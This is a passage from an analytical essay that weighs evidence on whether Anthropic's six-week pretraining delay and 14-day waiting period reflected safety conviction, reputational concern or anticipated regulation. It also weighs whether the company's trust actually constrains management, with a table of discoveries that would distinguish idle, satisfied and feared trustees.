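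The less prominent decisions may have slowed Anthropic more than the delay did. If 100 researchers left capabilities work, Anthropic would lose about 12 person-years of that work in only six weeks and 100 in a year. The forecasters also expect the 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect than the delay. They think that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. But Anthropic has described the waiting period as an experiment, so the company can easily end it.

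The delay therefore seems to have required little sacrifice, so on its own it is weak evidence of conviction. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is stronger evidence, because the threatened penalty was already public. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That would be good evidence if outsiders could check the cases, but he has an obvious interest in saying it.

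### Other reasons to delay

Safety researchers had been criticizing Anthropic for months. Nolan reports that several prominent ones had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company may have wanted to win back some of these critics or reassure its own staff.

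The timing only partly fits this explanation. Amodei wrote in September, well before the protest and the coalition's statement, that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities, so it is less likely that he took up the idea in November to answer them. The September essay could still have been a response to earlier criticism. It also made a later delay more attractive, because a chief executive who has publicly called for a slowdown looks insincere if he never slows down.

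The protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The six-week delay in pretraining does little to meet that demand. The 14-day wait goes slightly further, so criticism may explain the wait better than it explains the delay.

Anthropic may also have delayed training because it expected regulation. Lotz notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. In the same essay, Amodei set out principles for new legislation and presented Anthropic's actions as evidence that it believed in them. A company that expects new limits loses less by accepting mild ones early, and lawmakers may pay more attention to its proposals if it has already tried them. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals for limits on the same day, which suggests that both companies saw some advantage in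 joining the debate then.

Amodei's strategy makes concern for reputation especially hard to separate from conviction as a motive for the delay. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts responsible practices and attracts talented people who like them, which pushes competitors to copy the practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. A leader who sincerely believed in this strategy would want the delay to improve the company's reputation, so evidence that it did would not show that he was insincere.

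If it later emerged that Anthropic had secretly postponed another model, that would be better evidence, because concern for its public image could hardly explain the delay. Private messages would also help. They would favor the stated reasons if managers discussed weaknesses in their defenses for weeks and considered publicity only at the end, and the other explanations if the discussion began with Congress or the protesters. Either safety or reputation alone may have been enough to cause the delay.

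### Powers that nobody uses

There is no known case in which the trust has removed a director or stopped a model. Critics could take this as a sign that it does nothing, and supporters as a sign that the company behaves well. Neither conclusion follows, because there are at least three reasons why trustees might never intervene:

- They are idle. They lack the time, information or will to challenge management.
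- They are satisfied. They examine what management does and find nothing serious enough to oppose.
- Management fears them. It drops plans that it expects them to oppose, so they never have to act.

The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the third possibility the rule of anticipated reactions. Suppose managers would like to start ten training runs and know that the trustees would object to four. If the managers quietly drop those four, the trustees will see only the six they approve of. Someone who counted interventions would find none, even though the trustees' power had stopped four runs. We would expect years without a visible intervention under any of the three explanations, so the likelihood ratio between any two is close to 1.

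The training delay is an especially poor test of whether the trustees influence management. Trustees who exist to restrain management have little reason to intervene when it restrains itself, so they would have done nothing whether they were idle or satisfied. If management feared them, it might have delayed training to avoid a complaint, and they would still have taken no public action.

Other evidence is slightly more informative. One of the trust's board seats was still empty in October, about five months after a director resigned. That is a little more likely if the trustees are idle, though they may just have been searching carefully. The April revision of the safety policy gave the trust regular briefings and a role in outside reviews. Active trustees would probably ask for such powers, but management could also have offered them to improve the company's image.

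The table shows how well some possible discoveries would fit each explanation.

| Later discovery | Idle trustees | Satisfied trustees | Feared trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees first learned of the delay from Amodei's essay | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| They questioned managers closely about the delay and then agreed to it | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Managers had dropped another plan because they expected the trustees to object | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
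| Management overrode a written objection, and the trust did nothing | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Management overrode a written objection, and the trust replaced a director | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |

The last discovery would show that the trust was willing to use its power, but not whether management had been holding back out of fear before the dispute. Messages about abandoned plans would be much better evidence of that, but they are the least likely to become public, since a company has little reason to announce what it decided not to do.

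The decision on whether to begin training in January could provide some evidence. If Anthropic extended the delay after a competitor had released a better model and Anthropic's shares had fallen, the case for conviction would be stronger because the delay would clearly be hurting its business. If it started on time, records of the decision could show what the trustees were told about alignment and security, and whether any of them thought the new standard was still unmet.
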